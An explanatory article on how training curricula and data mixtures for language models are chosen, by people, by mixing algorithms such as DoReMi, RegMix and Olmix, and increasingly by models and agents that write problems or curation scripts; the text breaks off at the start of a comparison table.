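# How AI models come to choose their own training data and tasks

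## What does it mean for a model to design its own training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its abilities come from training and are not programmed by hand. During training, the network processes an enormous body of text and exercises in batches, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. The training curriculum is what the model trains on, in what proportions and in what order, and someone or something has to choose it.

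People used to write the whole curriculum. Algorithms and AI models now do part of that work, and the phrase "the model designs its own training" covers several quite different arrangements. One small example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a developer wants a model that can solve arithmetic word problems such as this: "A baker makes 24 rolls, sells 9 and packs the rest in bags of five. How many bags does she fill?"

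### How a model learns to count the bags

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads a huge quantity of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage the model sees the baker's problem only if some web page or worksheet in that text contains it. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers publish their data as well as their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with data meant to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage on long documents.

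A training set's data mixture is the share of it that comes from each source. These shares can differ from those in the text the developer collected. If worksheets make up 1% of the collected text, the developer can raise them to 5% of the mixture by repeating them or leaving out other material. The Olmo team built a mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For the baker's problem, an example would be a worked solution: 24 minus 9 is 15, 15 divided by 5 is 3, so she fills three bags. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now the text shows it how to reason. Good worked solutions are expensive because a person or a stronger model has to write each one.

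Reinforcement learning with a verifier doesn't require them. The developer needs only a problem and a way to check the answer. The verifier is the program or rule that checks the answer. In this example, the verifier compares the model's final number with the stored answer, 3, and for a coding task it might run a unit test. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. If the model makes eight rollouts on the baker's problem and the verifier accepts two, the model's success rate p on that problem is 2/8, or 0.25.

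*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a widely used scoring method that compares a model's rollouts on the same problem. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step then makes the reasoning in the correct rollouts more probable and the reasoning in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so there is no difference to learn from. Whether a problem is useful can therefore change as the model improves, which is a large part of the reason to choose problems according to the model's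 progress.

### Easy problems first

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the idea of giving a network its examples in a planned order. It built on a 1993 suggestion by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which others had since disputed, to start a network on the easier parts of a task and raise the difficulty gradually. In the paper's definition, P(z) is the distribution of the full set of examples the network should eventually learn from. Each example z gets a weight W<sub>λ</sub>(z) between 0 and 1, and at step λ the network trains on the reweighted distribution Q<sub>λ</sub>(z) ∝ W<sub>λ</sub>(z)P(z). As λ goes from 0 to 1, no weight may fall, the variety of the examples (the entropy of Q<sub>λ</sub>) must rise, and at the end every weight is 1. A curriculum for word problems might start with one-step sums and then add two-step ones while keeping the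 one-step sums.

In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of the maximum training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the extra examples alone do not explain the gain. In another, a small language model began with the 5,000 most frequent words and added 5,000 more with each pass through Wikipedia. Its average log rank for the correct next word was slightly better than that of a model trained on all 20,000 words from the start (2.78 against 2.83, where lower is better), and the difference was statistically significant.

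People made all the choices in these experiments. They decided what counted as easy, and Bengio and colleagues admit that they set the pace arbitrarily. They proposed that a learner might instead concentrate on examples "neither too easy nor too hard" for its current state, which would automate at least the pace. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt, with an algorithm that picked tasks by how fast the network was learning from them. It halved training time in some cases, but choosing tasks uniformly at random was often surprisingly hard to beat. POET, a 2019 system, went further and generated new obstacle courses for simulated walkers as they improved.

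### Five degrees of delegation

How much of the choice has left human hands? It helps to separate five degrees.

1. People choose everything: the data, the proportions and the order.
2. People choose the sources, and an algorithm sets their proportions.
3. People supply a pool of problems, and the model's success rate picks the ones it trains on.
4. A model writes the problems.
5. An AI agent runs the whole cycle of data experiments.

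When people choose everything, a team decides how many worksheets go into pretraining, buys or writes a few thousand word problems for later training, and sorts them by difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers and data workers who collect, clean, curate and standardise raw data before training begins. Software does much of this work, such as removing millions of duplicate and harmful pages, but people decide which filters to use and how strict to make them. They rely on what researchers call research taste, a hard-to-explain judgement about which choices are worth trying.

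The developer still chooses the sources, such as web pages, code, books and worksheets, when an algorithm sets how much of each to use. The algorithm commonly does this by training many proxy models (small models that stand in for the large one) on different mixtures and using their scores to predict which mixture will suit the large model best. Ettinger and colleagues used a method of this kind, which they call token-constrained mixing, for Olmo 3's pretraining data. *Olmix* (2026) presents a framework for mixing data throughout a language model's development.

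Selection by success rate works problem by problem. For example, a model might have a bank of 50,000 word problems with answers. It tries a batch, the verifier marks the attempts, and a rule uses the marks to guide further training, perhaps by skipping problems the model now always gets right. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, a curriculum driven by the learner's own measured performance. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a version for fine-tuning in which the learner answers every problem but asks a teacher for a worked solution only when the verifier has marked its answer wrong. They note that developers have already built autocurricula into large reinforcement learning systems, partly to save computation and partly to keep training stable. However, the model can practise only what is in the bank, so it will not practise percentages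 if nobody included a problem about them.

A model that writes its own problems does not have that limit. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) describes a system with two roles, a "Curriculum Scout" that proposes mathematics problems and a learner that trains on them. In every round, the Scout gets the same written instruction, which asks for an original competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students would solve and leaves the branch of mathematics open. Because no person wrote these problems, no person has checked their answers. The Scout supplies an answer with each problem, but the system does not train on it. Instead, the system treats the answer on which the learner's own attempts agree as correct. If the learner's attempts at the baker's problem agreed on four bags, the system would treat four as the right answer.

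At the far end, an agent (a model that can run commands, write files and act over many steps) takes over the work of the data researcher. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, built a test of this called Curation-Bench. The agent receives a pool of data and a limit on how many examples it may use. It inspects the pool and writes a data policy, which is a script that turns the pool into a training set. A fixed procedure trains a model on that set and tests it, and the agent reads the scores, writes a note on its hypothesis and revises the script. In symbols, a policy π receives the score

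S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(D))),

where D is the pool, M₀ the starting model, T the training procedure and E the set of tests. The agent controls π and nothing else. People fixed the other four terms, and an automatic audit rejects any training set that overlaps with the test questions. So "the whole cycle" means the cycle of data experiments. What the model ought to be good at remains a human decision, made when somebody picked E. Other groups have loosened other parts of the set-up: *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) has agents improve a model in several domains at once and draw on data that changes.

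The five degrees describe decisions, and a single model can involve several of them. An algorithm helped set Olmo 3's pretraining proportions, while for midtraining its developers tested sources one at a time and then tried out candidate mixtures. Yang and colleagues use a scale from L0 to L4 for how little supervision a model gets, which the five degrees do not measure. The lower levels of that scale concern who judges the model's answers. L3, one of the upper levels, covers any training in which the system selects, reorganises or generates tasks as it goes, so it groups picking problems from a human bank with writing new ones. For the question here, those two should be kept separate.

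### Two senses of "chooses"

They belong apart because "the model chooses" means different things in the two cases.

In selection by success rate, the model chooses its training problems roughly as a runner's pulse chooses the speed of a treadmill with a heart-rate programme. The model attempts problems, the verifier counts successes, and a rule that people wrote converts the count into the next batch. The model never represents the question of what to study next. Algorithmic mixing also counts as choosing in this sense, though more weakly, because the numbers usually come from proxy models and the large model may not yet exist.

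Models that write problems and agents that run data experiments choose in a stronger sense, because they write what they choose, whether a problem or a script. People still steer the choice, sometimes closely. For example, the Scout's instruction names a difficulty and lists acceptable branches of mathematics. But countless problems satisfy such an instruction, and the model's weights determine which one enters training.

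There is a fairly practical way to tell the senses apart. Give an outsider the rule, the pool and the record of success rates, and ask for the odds that a particular problem comes up next. For a selection rule the outsider can calculate them. For a problem-writing model the outsider would have to run the model itself, and even then would get a sample of what it might write. (When people choose everything, the model chooses in neither sense, and the outsider would have to ask the people.)

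Real systems mix the two. In *ANCORA* (2026), where the tasks come from formal program verification, a model receives an existing problem and is told to write either a slightly harder extension or a smaller stepping stone. The system chooses between these adaptively, so a rule controls the difficulty and the model supplies the content. In *EvoMCP* (2026), a model called the "curriculum planner" reads a diagnosis of the student model and assigns weights to different kinds of task, but its instructions forbid it to write the tasks. The planner fits the stronger sense, even though it returns only weights and settings, because it uses judgement where a mixing algorithm would use a formula.

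In the theoretical literature, the meaning of "design" can easily shift. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts selecting problems from a large collection with the more ambitious aim of a learner that designs its own. Its learner splits a long computation into shorter ones, learns those and joins the results, much as a pupil might practise "24 minus 9" before attempting the problem about the bags. These shorter problems are new, but the learner produces them by following an algorithm that the researchers wrote, so it designs its training only in the weaker sense, by rule.

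When a model is said to design its own training, the model choosing the data may not be the one being trained. The two can be the same network, but in Curation-Bench, commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex chose data for different, much smaller models.

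## Why was choosing training data left to human judgement?

Developers settled much of the choice of training data by experience and intuition, even though the problem seems suited to a search algorithm. The options are mostly numbers, such as the share of code in the mixture, and the outcome is a test score. Developers still relied on judgement because there are too many options, each trial is expensive, the scores are noisy, and small trials can mislead about large models.

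### Ninety thousand mixtures

Suppose a developer has ten sources (web pages, code, books, arithmetic worksheets and so on) and sets their shares in steps of 10%. A mixture is then a way of dealing out ten blocks of 10% among ten sources. To count the ways, put the ten blocks in a line and add nine dividers, each marking where one source's blocks end and the next source's begin. The line has 19 positions and the dividers take 9 of them, so the number of mixtures is

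C(19, 9) = 19! / (9! × 10!) = 92,378.

A developer who sets each source's share of the training data in steps of 5% can mix ten sources in 10,015,005 ways. They must also decide how strictly to filter each source and in what order to present the data.

The list of sources also changes during development. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) describes how Olmo 3's developers replaced one collection of web pages with another, swapped their code data for a more educational selection and sorted a body of scientific papers by field. After each such change, the best proportions for the old list may not be the best for the new one.

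Developers can shrink the search by fixing some of the numbers by judgement. DeepMind's 2021 language model Gopher had six sources of training data. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the team set Wikipedia at 2%, enough for one full pass through it, and code at 3%, because they wanted to train the model mainly on text but include some code. They then tested ways to divide the other 95% among the remaining four sources. In steps of 10%, there are 3,003 possible mixtures of six sources but only 286 of four. However, the team chose the 3% for code based on the kind of model they wanted, and their trials could not correct it.

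### What one trial costs

The surest way to test a mixture is to train the full-sized model on it. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) report how long it took to train each of the Gaperon models, a French–English family from the French research institute Inria. The middle one, with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), took 27 days on 256 graphics processors, or 164,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, trying all 92,378 mixtures one after another on the same machines would take about 6,800 years.

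The Gaperon team had three months on a national computing cluster, including data transfer and setup, so they trained all three models at once and could not restart any run that failed.

High costs also mean that developers accept known mistakes. When OpenAI prepared the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, it tried to remove text that overlapped with its test questions, but a bug left some in. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI estimated how much the overlap had inflated the scores.

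### Scores that move on their own

Two models trained on identical data get different scores because each run starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 bodies of text, using three seeds for each. For some of these, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

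That is enough to hide a real improvement. Suppose one mixture is truly better by 1 point and every run has a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the better mixture wins a single comparison about 64% of the time. To pick the right one 95% of the time, the developer would need about 22 runs of each. *The Recipe for Success* (2024), from the cloud data company Snowflake, says that its engineers simply treated results within a few percentage points of each other as equal when they compared sets of code for their Arctic model.

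Some tests are much worse than others in this respect. *Signal and Noise* (2025) analyses 30 benchmarks (standard tests) using 375 models. The signal is how much scores on a benchmark differ between models, and the noise is how much one model's score varies near the end of training. Benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were more reliable for making decisions from small experiments.

The scoring method also matters. Small models get almost every programming question wrong, so Magnusson and colleagues learned almost nothing about which corpus was better from the models' accuracy on two programming benchmarks. When they instead measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, they could pick the better corpus in about 80% of comparisons. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

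### Small models as stand-ins

Developers cut the cost of trials by running them on small models, assuming the data that suits a small model will also suit a large one. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of the 25 corpora with three seeds. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours to train, although the team stopped many of the repeat runs early.

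For every pair of corpora A and B, they asked whether the small models picked the same winner as the 1-billion-parameter models, whose scores they averaged over ten multiple-choice tests and three seeds. Their measure is

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ<sub>A</sub> − ŷ<sub>B</sub>) = sign(y<sub>A</sub> − y<sub>B</sub>)],

where P is the set of pairs, y is a corpus's score at the large size and ŷ is the score predicted from small models. The bracket counts 1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they do not. Guessing would give 0.5.

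Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, or roughly 240 of the 300 pairs that 25 corpora form. That is a good result for about 2% of the computation. The errors probably fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, which are the ones a developer is likely to be unsure about, though choosing the worse of two similar corpora also does less harm. It is unclear how well the 80% figure applies to bigger models, since the largest in the study had only 1 billion parameters.

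A more elaborate method is to train several small models of increasing size on each corpus and extend the trend. The version in DataDecide first fits the model's prediction error, or loss L, as a function of the computation C, and then fits accuracy as a function of loss:

L(C) = A/C<sup>α</sup> + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e<sup>−k(L − L₀)</sup>) + b.

The constants A, α, E, a, k, L₀ and b are fitted to the small runs. In principle, extrapolating from these fits can identify a corpus that trails at small sizes but overtakes others at larger ones, which a ranking at one size cannot. But none of the eight variants Magnusson and colleagues tried beat the simple ranking for the same amount of computation. They often saw trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

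Some effects of training data barely appear in small models. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 and tested them on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each year of mismatch between the training text and the test lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average, and the average correlation between mismatch and lost performance was 0.61. For a model with 20 million parameters, the figures were 0.08 points and 0.07. A team that tested only the smaller model would have concluded that the age of the text hardly matters.

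### Can a developer judge the text by reading it?

Experts would need far fewer trials if they could predict how a body of text would affect a model by looking at it. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues tested several common beliefs about these effects by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They concluded that the effects of a filter can't be predicted from the character of the text.

Their quality filter was a classifier that scored web pages by their resemblance to trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books. Removing the worst-scoring 9% of a large web dataset raised performance on question-answering tests by 2.5% on average. The classifier rated academic and biomedical text among the lowest in quality, yet performance on questions in those two fields rose the most, by 6.4% and 6.1%. It rated books among the highest, but performance on questions about books fell by 2.2%. Removing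 the best-scoring text instead of the worst improved results on books by 2.1%.

Choosing sources by subject was no more dependable. Removing academic papers from another dataset raised performance on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing general web pages lowered it by 5.9%, perhaps because the web covers so many academic topics. Scores vary enough between runs that the 2.2% rise may be noise. The 5.9% drop is less likely to be noise, and it goes against the natural guess that a model learns a subject best from text that looks like that subject.

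Reading the data still helps developers find the worst of it. Heineman advises them to inspect their data often, since anyone can spot spam or pages that are not language at all. Once the obvious problems are gone, developers have to determine whether a legible page is useful for a particular task, and Heineman says this is the "time to switch from intuition to experimentation".

### How developers chose in practice

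GPT-3 is the classic example of a mixture set by hand. Its developers gave the sources weights that were not proportional to their size. The share of available text below is calculated from the token counts.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of available text | Weight in training | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web crawl | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages collected by following links) | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
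| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* states that the model was trained more heavily on the datasets "we view as higher-quality". The developers trained it on all of Wikipedia more than three times, but on less than half of the filtered web crawl. They expected the repetition to make the model fit the repeated text a little too closely, but judged the better data worth it.

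Four years later, Snowflake tried to do better than this with an algorithm. Its engineers began with the published mixture of Meta's first LLaMA model, then tried DoReMi, which uses a small proxy model to set the weights. DoReMi arrived at a mixture close to LLaMA's even when it started with each source weighted by its size, which is a point in favour of both. But it also raised Wikipedia's share and lowered the shares of scientific papers and a question-and-answer site, and the new mixture did not improve the benchmark scores of Snowflake's 350-million-parameter test models. The engineers suspected that the papers were too hard for a small model. They compared this to letting schoolchildren choose the textbooks and having them throw out advanced calculus because they could not follow it.

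After that, Arctic's engineers went back to running as many small trials as they could, guided by hints in other developers' papers and by their own intuitions. Pretraining had three phases. Before the second and third, the engineers looked at the scores so far and added data in the areas they wanted to improve, raising code and science to 25%. They describe the exact fractions as "mostly an intuition call", backed by many experiments. They say steady progress across the phases validated the approach, but this is weak evidence because a model usually improves with more training anyway. The exact weights may have mattered less than the effort spent on them implies. When the engineers removed duplicates aggressively and left every source in proportion to its size, the results were comparable to those of the original weighted mixture.

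The Gaperon team also changed the data mixture during training, using up to six in succession. The first held filtered web pages and other high-quality text. The second added less than 2% of instruction-like data, such as questions with answers. The third cut the share of web pages in favour of code, mathematics and synthetic text, and the fourth added the training questions of popular benchmarks. The fifth raised instruction-like data to about 20%, a figure the team took from an earlier Olmo model. The sixth deliberately included benchmark test questions, for a separate version of the models intended to show the effects of such cheating.

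Godey and colleagues changed the data mixture or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when benchmark scores stopped rising. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an immediate jump in scores after the switch to the second mixture, but improved very little over the next 1.5 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model kept improving up to the end of its fifth mixture. Without a second run that stayed on the old mixture, nobody can say how much of any gain came from the new data. The finished models scored below many rival models on benchmarks. The researchers list several choices they could not check at full scale, including the filter, the frequent changes of mixture and the early use of instruction-like data, but they doubt that these choices explain most of the gap.

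### Research taste

These teams needed research taste. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, uses the term for judgements such as which problems are worth working on, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach.

The cases above show all of this. The Gopher team decided that it was not worth searching for the best share of code, and Snowflake's engineers decided that DoReMi's mixture was not worth pursuing. The Gaperon team had to decide which results to trust, because their measures disagreed. They had filtered their data for well-written text. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored below two rivals on science benchmarks, but a larger model used as a judge rated its continuations of scientific abstracts better than theirs. Whether the filter worked depends on which measure one trusts, and more trials with the same measures would not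 settle that.

Anthropic says people have the advantage in taste "for now". It reports that its Claude models already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. It gives two reasons to expect people's advantage to matter less. First, taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, and an early test of how well Claude picks the next step in a research session suggests this. Second, Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so people who only set the direction could steer far more work than before. Much of the evidence is internal to Anthropic, which sells these models. The company also acknowledges that more computation and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

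It is hard to say how good human taste in data has been. Magnusson and colleagues point out that developers had usually validated their methods by training one large model on the chosen data and finding that it did well, without seeing how the rejected data would have done. A researcher can therefore build a reputation for good taste without anyone learning whether a different choice would have been better.

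### Recipes that stayed private

Outsiders could learn something about taste from a full record of what each team tried and why, but few such records exist. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that the developers of many of the most prominent models hadn't explained how they chose their data. Other developers named their procedures but rarely explained why they chose them or what effect the procedures had. Newcomers had to rely on intuition and precedent. When Snowflake looked for a starting point a year later, most reports on new models mentioned only "data from various web sources". This helps explain why its engineers started from LLaMA's mixture, one of the few in print.

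Even a relatively informative report can leave out most of the details of how the training data was put together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers trained several small models on a candidate mixture, used them to predict a large model's performance, repeated this for other mixtures and then tested the chosen candidate on a larger model. They also used a classifier to cut back subjects overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The paper summarizes the final mixture as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These shares aren't enough to rebuild the training set, because each could cover any number of sources.

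Some groups publish far more than others. Heineman reserves the term "fully open" for models released with their weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, the code and documentation. Outsiders get only the finished network of an open-weight model, and can only query a closed one. Gaperon's developers released their data, their checkpoints and the exact proportions of their data mixtures. Rejected options are harder to find, even among open projects. The developers of DCLM, a widely used open web dataset, released their best data and a model trained on it, but Magnusson and colleagues note that they did not release the models from the experiments that led them to that data.

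## How do algorithms set the mixture and order of pretraining data?

Mixing algorithms set the proportion of each data source by minimising a number, usually a loss that small models can estimate with little compute, rather than by a researcher's intuition. They differ in which loss they use and in how many small models they need. DoReMi trains two, while RegMix trained 512. Other algorithms score individual documents within a source and discard the low-scoring ones.

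### DoReMi: more weight where a small model lags

Suppose a developer mixes web pages, code and arithmetic worksheets, and a small model has a high loss on the code. The developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the model needs more code or whether the code contains a lot of text that is inherently hard to predict, such as passwords and arbitrary file names. More text of that kind would teach the model little.

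*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) separates text a model can still learn from unpredictable text by training two small models of the same size. The reference model trains on a starting mixture in the ordinary way. The proxy model then trains from scratch, and at each step the algorithm measures the excess loss on each source, which is how far the proxy's loss exceeds the finished reference model's loss on the same text. The excess loss is small for unpredictable text, because the reference model also does badly there, and small for very easy text, because the proxy soon does well. A large excess loss indicates text that a model of this size can learn but the proxy has not learned yet.

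The objective is

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>α</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> [L<sub>i</sub>(θ) − L<sub>i</sub>(ref)],

where α<sub>i</sub> is the share of source i, θ stands for the proxy's internal weights and L<sub>i</sub> is the average loss per token on source i. For any given proxy, the maximum puts the whole mixture on the source with the largest excess loss, so training has to bring down the worst gap. The algorithm moves towards that source gradually. After each batch it multiplies every share by a factor that grows with the excess loss λ<sub>i</sub>, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

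α<sub>i</sub> ← α<sub>i</sub>e<sup>ηλ<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub>e<sup>ηλ<sub>j</sub></sup>.

Xie and colleagues set the step size η to 1. They counted the excess loss as zero on any token where the proxy model had a lower loss than the reference model, and mixed in a small amount of the equal mixture so that no source's weight could fall to zero.

If the three sources start with a third each and the excess losses are 0.3 for code, 0.1 for web pages and 0 for worksheets, one update gives 39% code, 32% web pages and 29% worksheets. Ten updates with the same losses would give 84%, 11% and 4%, although in a real run the excess loss on code would shrink as the proxy trained on more of it. DoReMi then averages the shares over all the steps, and the large model trains on that fixed mixture.

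Xie and colleagues tried this on the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, using models of 280 million parameters to set the mixture for a model of 8 billion. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific preprints fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model needed 75,000 steps to match the final accuracy of a model trained for 200,000 steps on the Pile's default mixture, and it finished 6.5 points ahead on average over five tasks. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. Loss fell on all 22 sources, even those whose share had dropped. The researchers suspect that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, which leaves room for text that helps with the other sources.

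DoReMi did less well in other tests. On a dataset with only eight sources, one round did about as well as giving each source an equal share. A second round, starting from the first round's mixture, matched shares that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. A proxy with 1 billion parameters also produced a quite different mixture for the Pile, centred on another web collection, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on it improved less. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which seems to work worse on larger proxies. The recommended mixture therefore depends on the size of the proxy. This is consistent with the results of Snowflake's engineers, who gained nothing from DoReMi.

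### Predicting a mixture's score

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) treated the choice of mixture as a prediction problem. They trained many tiny models on random mixtures, recorded each model's score, and fitted a predictor to the results. They then used it to predict scores for a huge number of untried mixtures, and trained a large model on an average of the mixtures with the best predicted scores.

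*Olmix* uses the same procedure with a formula that is simple enough to work by hand. The predicted loss on test i is

f<sub>i</sub>(p) = c<sub>i</sub> + exp(A<sub>i</sub> · p),

where p lists the shares, c<sub>i</sub> is a floor, and A<sub>i</sub> holds one number per source for that source's effect on the test (negative if it helps). For m sources, the Olmix team recommends at least 3(m + 1) proxy models, which makes 12 for web pages, code and worksheets.

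Call the three shares w, k and s, and let the tests cover reading, programming and arithmetic. Say the proxies with no worksheets have a loss of 2.00 on arithmetic, those with 10% have 1.45 and those with 25% have 1.14. The loss drops steeply and then levels off, and the curve 1 + e<sup>−8s</sup> fits it. If the other proxy scores give 1 + e<sup>−2w</sup> for reading and 1 + e<sup>−4k</sup> for programming, the average predicted loss is

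1 + (e<sup>−2w</sup> + e<sup>−4k</sup> + e<sup>−8s</sup>) / 3, with w + k + s = 1.

This is lowest at 37% web pages, 36% code and 27% worksheets, and the calculation can find that mixture even if no proxy trained on it. At that point, shifting a little weight from one source to another raises one test's loss by as much as it lowers another's. A real fit would also include cross-effects, since code may help with arithmetic. If the developer had kept only the arithmetic test, the same calculation would give a mixture of 100% worksheets.

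Data can also run out. If the full run takes 100 billion tokens and only 5 billion tokens of worksheets exist, a 27% share requires more than five passes over them. A developer who allows at most four passes caps worksheets at 20%, and the best mixture becomes 42% web pages, 38% code and 20% worksheets.

For RegMix, Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxy models, each with about 1 million parameters, on mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. Together, the proxies took about 2% of the computation of one 1-billion-parameter run. Their predictor, a combination of many decision trees, scored a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds. When they trained 64 larger models on new mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings of these mixtures had a correlation of 0.97.

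The researchers then compared 1-billion-parameter models on 14 benchmarks. RegMix's mixture averaged 47.3, against 45.1 for the Pile's hand-set shares and 46.8 for DoReMi, which needed about ten times as much computation to find its mixture. However, the researchers had taken DoReMi's shares from the DoReMi paper and rescaled them to fit 17 sources, which may have lowered its score. A model trained only on the Pile's web pages also averaged 46.8, and choosing that data required no proxy model.

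That simple mixture came from an earlier finding that a model's loss on general web pages tracked its benchmark scores most closely. Liu and colleagues had expected loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide. Because of this finding, they set RegMix to minimise web loss. Much of the improvement over the hand-set mixture may come from this choice of target, since training on web pages alone produced most of that improvement.

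### Choices the recipes left unexplained

Several groups have published variants of this approach, and *Olmix* compares six of them. The groups used proxies ranging from 1 million parameters to the full size of the target model and trained between 4 and 512 of them, seldom explaining these choices. Each group proposed its own formula and reported that it fitted well. So researchers still relied on intuition for several decisions, although the method was meant to replace it.

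The Olmix team at the Allen Institute tested seven of these choices, mostly by training 1-billion-parameter models on the mixtures that each option produced. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as the larger models did, with a correlation of about 0.9, while proxies with 1 million reached only 0.73. The team found in RegMix's public code that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters, which may explain why RegMix's results seem to contradict this finding.

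The best formula depended on how many proxies the team trained. One formula did best with 25 proxies, the decision trees needed more than 118, and the log-linear formula above was the best overall. So each group may have been right that its own formula was best for the number of proxies it trained. The number of proxies needed grew in proportion to the number of sources, whereas earlier researchers had assumed it grew with the square of that number.

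The team also found that the mixture minimizing the formula did not produce the best model. Some of the predicted advantage of an extreme mixture is error in the fit. Adding a penalty for departing from the sources' natural proportions produced a better model, even though its predicted score was worse.

Training a full set of proxy models after each change to the list of sources takes a lot of compute, so Olmix reuses old ratios. If three sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50% and the developer adds a fourth, the method bundles the first three together and searches only for the split between the bundle and the new source. If the best split gives 40% to the bundle and 60% to the new source, the four shares become 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

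Reusing earlier proportions took 216 proxy runs over five changes to the set of sources, which ended at 64, while recomputing everything would have taken 832. The resulting model improved by 11.6% over one trained on natural proportions, compared with 12.2% for full recomputation. These are gains in how well the model predicts correct answers, not points of accuracy, and the comparison did not include a mixture set by an experienced researcher. Reuse works less well when new and old sources help with the same tests. For example, adding a code collection changes how many web pages about software the model needs, so the team recomputed that share as well.

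### Models that rate documents

A mixture gives every page in a source the same weight, even though a web crawl contains both textbooks and spam. Two widely used open datasets from 2024 were built with a model that rates individual pages.

For FineWeb-Edu, researchers at Hugging Face prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at the school level. Scoring trillions of tokens this way would have taken too much compute, so they collected about 460,000 of the model's ratings and trained a small classifier to imitate them. They kept pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher, which removed 92% of the text. A model trained on the remaining text scored 37% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on the unfiltered text.

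DataComp-LM, the project behind the DCLM dataset, used examples instead of a prompt to select web pages. Its developers trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary web pages from text they considered good: answers to instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

In both cases, researchers express their taste once, in the prompt or the examples, and software applies it to billions of pages. Outsiders can read and dispute the prompt, which they can't do with a researcher's hunch. But Longpre and colleagues' experiments with an older quality classifier showed that a page that looks good does not necessarily improve a model. The FineWeb-Edu gains are also on school and exam questions, where a preference for school-like text should help most.

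Models can rate whole sources too. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes MEDU, a method in which existing language models estimate how useful each source would be. These estimates replace a compute-intensive series of trial runs, so MEDU relies on a model's estimates instead of the measurements that RegMix uses.

### How do learned mixtures compare with equal shares?

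The simplest rule gives every source the same share and needs no trial runs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this stratified sampling in *Aioli* and use it as the baseline for several learned methods. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. With equal shares, perplexity ranged from about 17 to 47 across the six combinations.

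| Method | Extra training runs | Combinations where it beat equal shares | Best change in perplexity | Worst change in perplexity |
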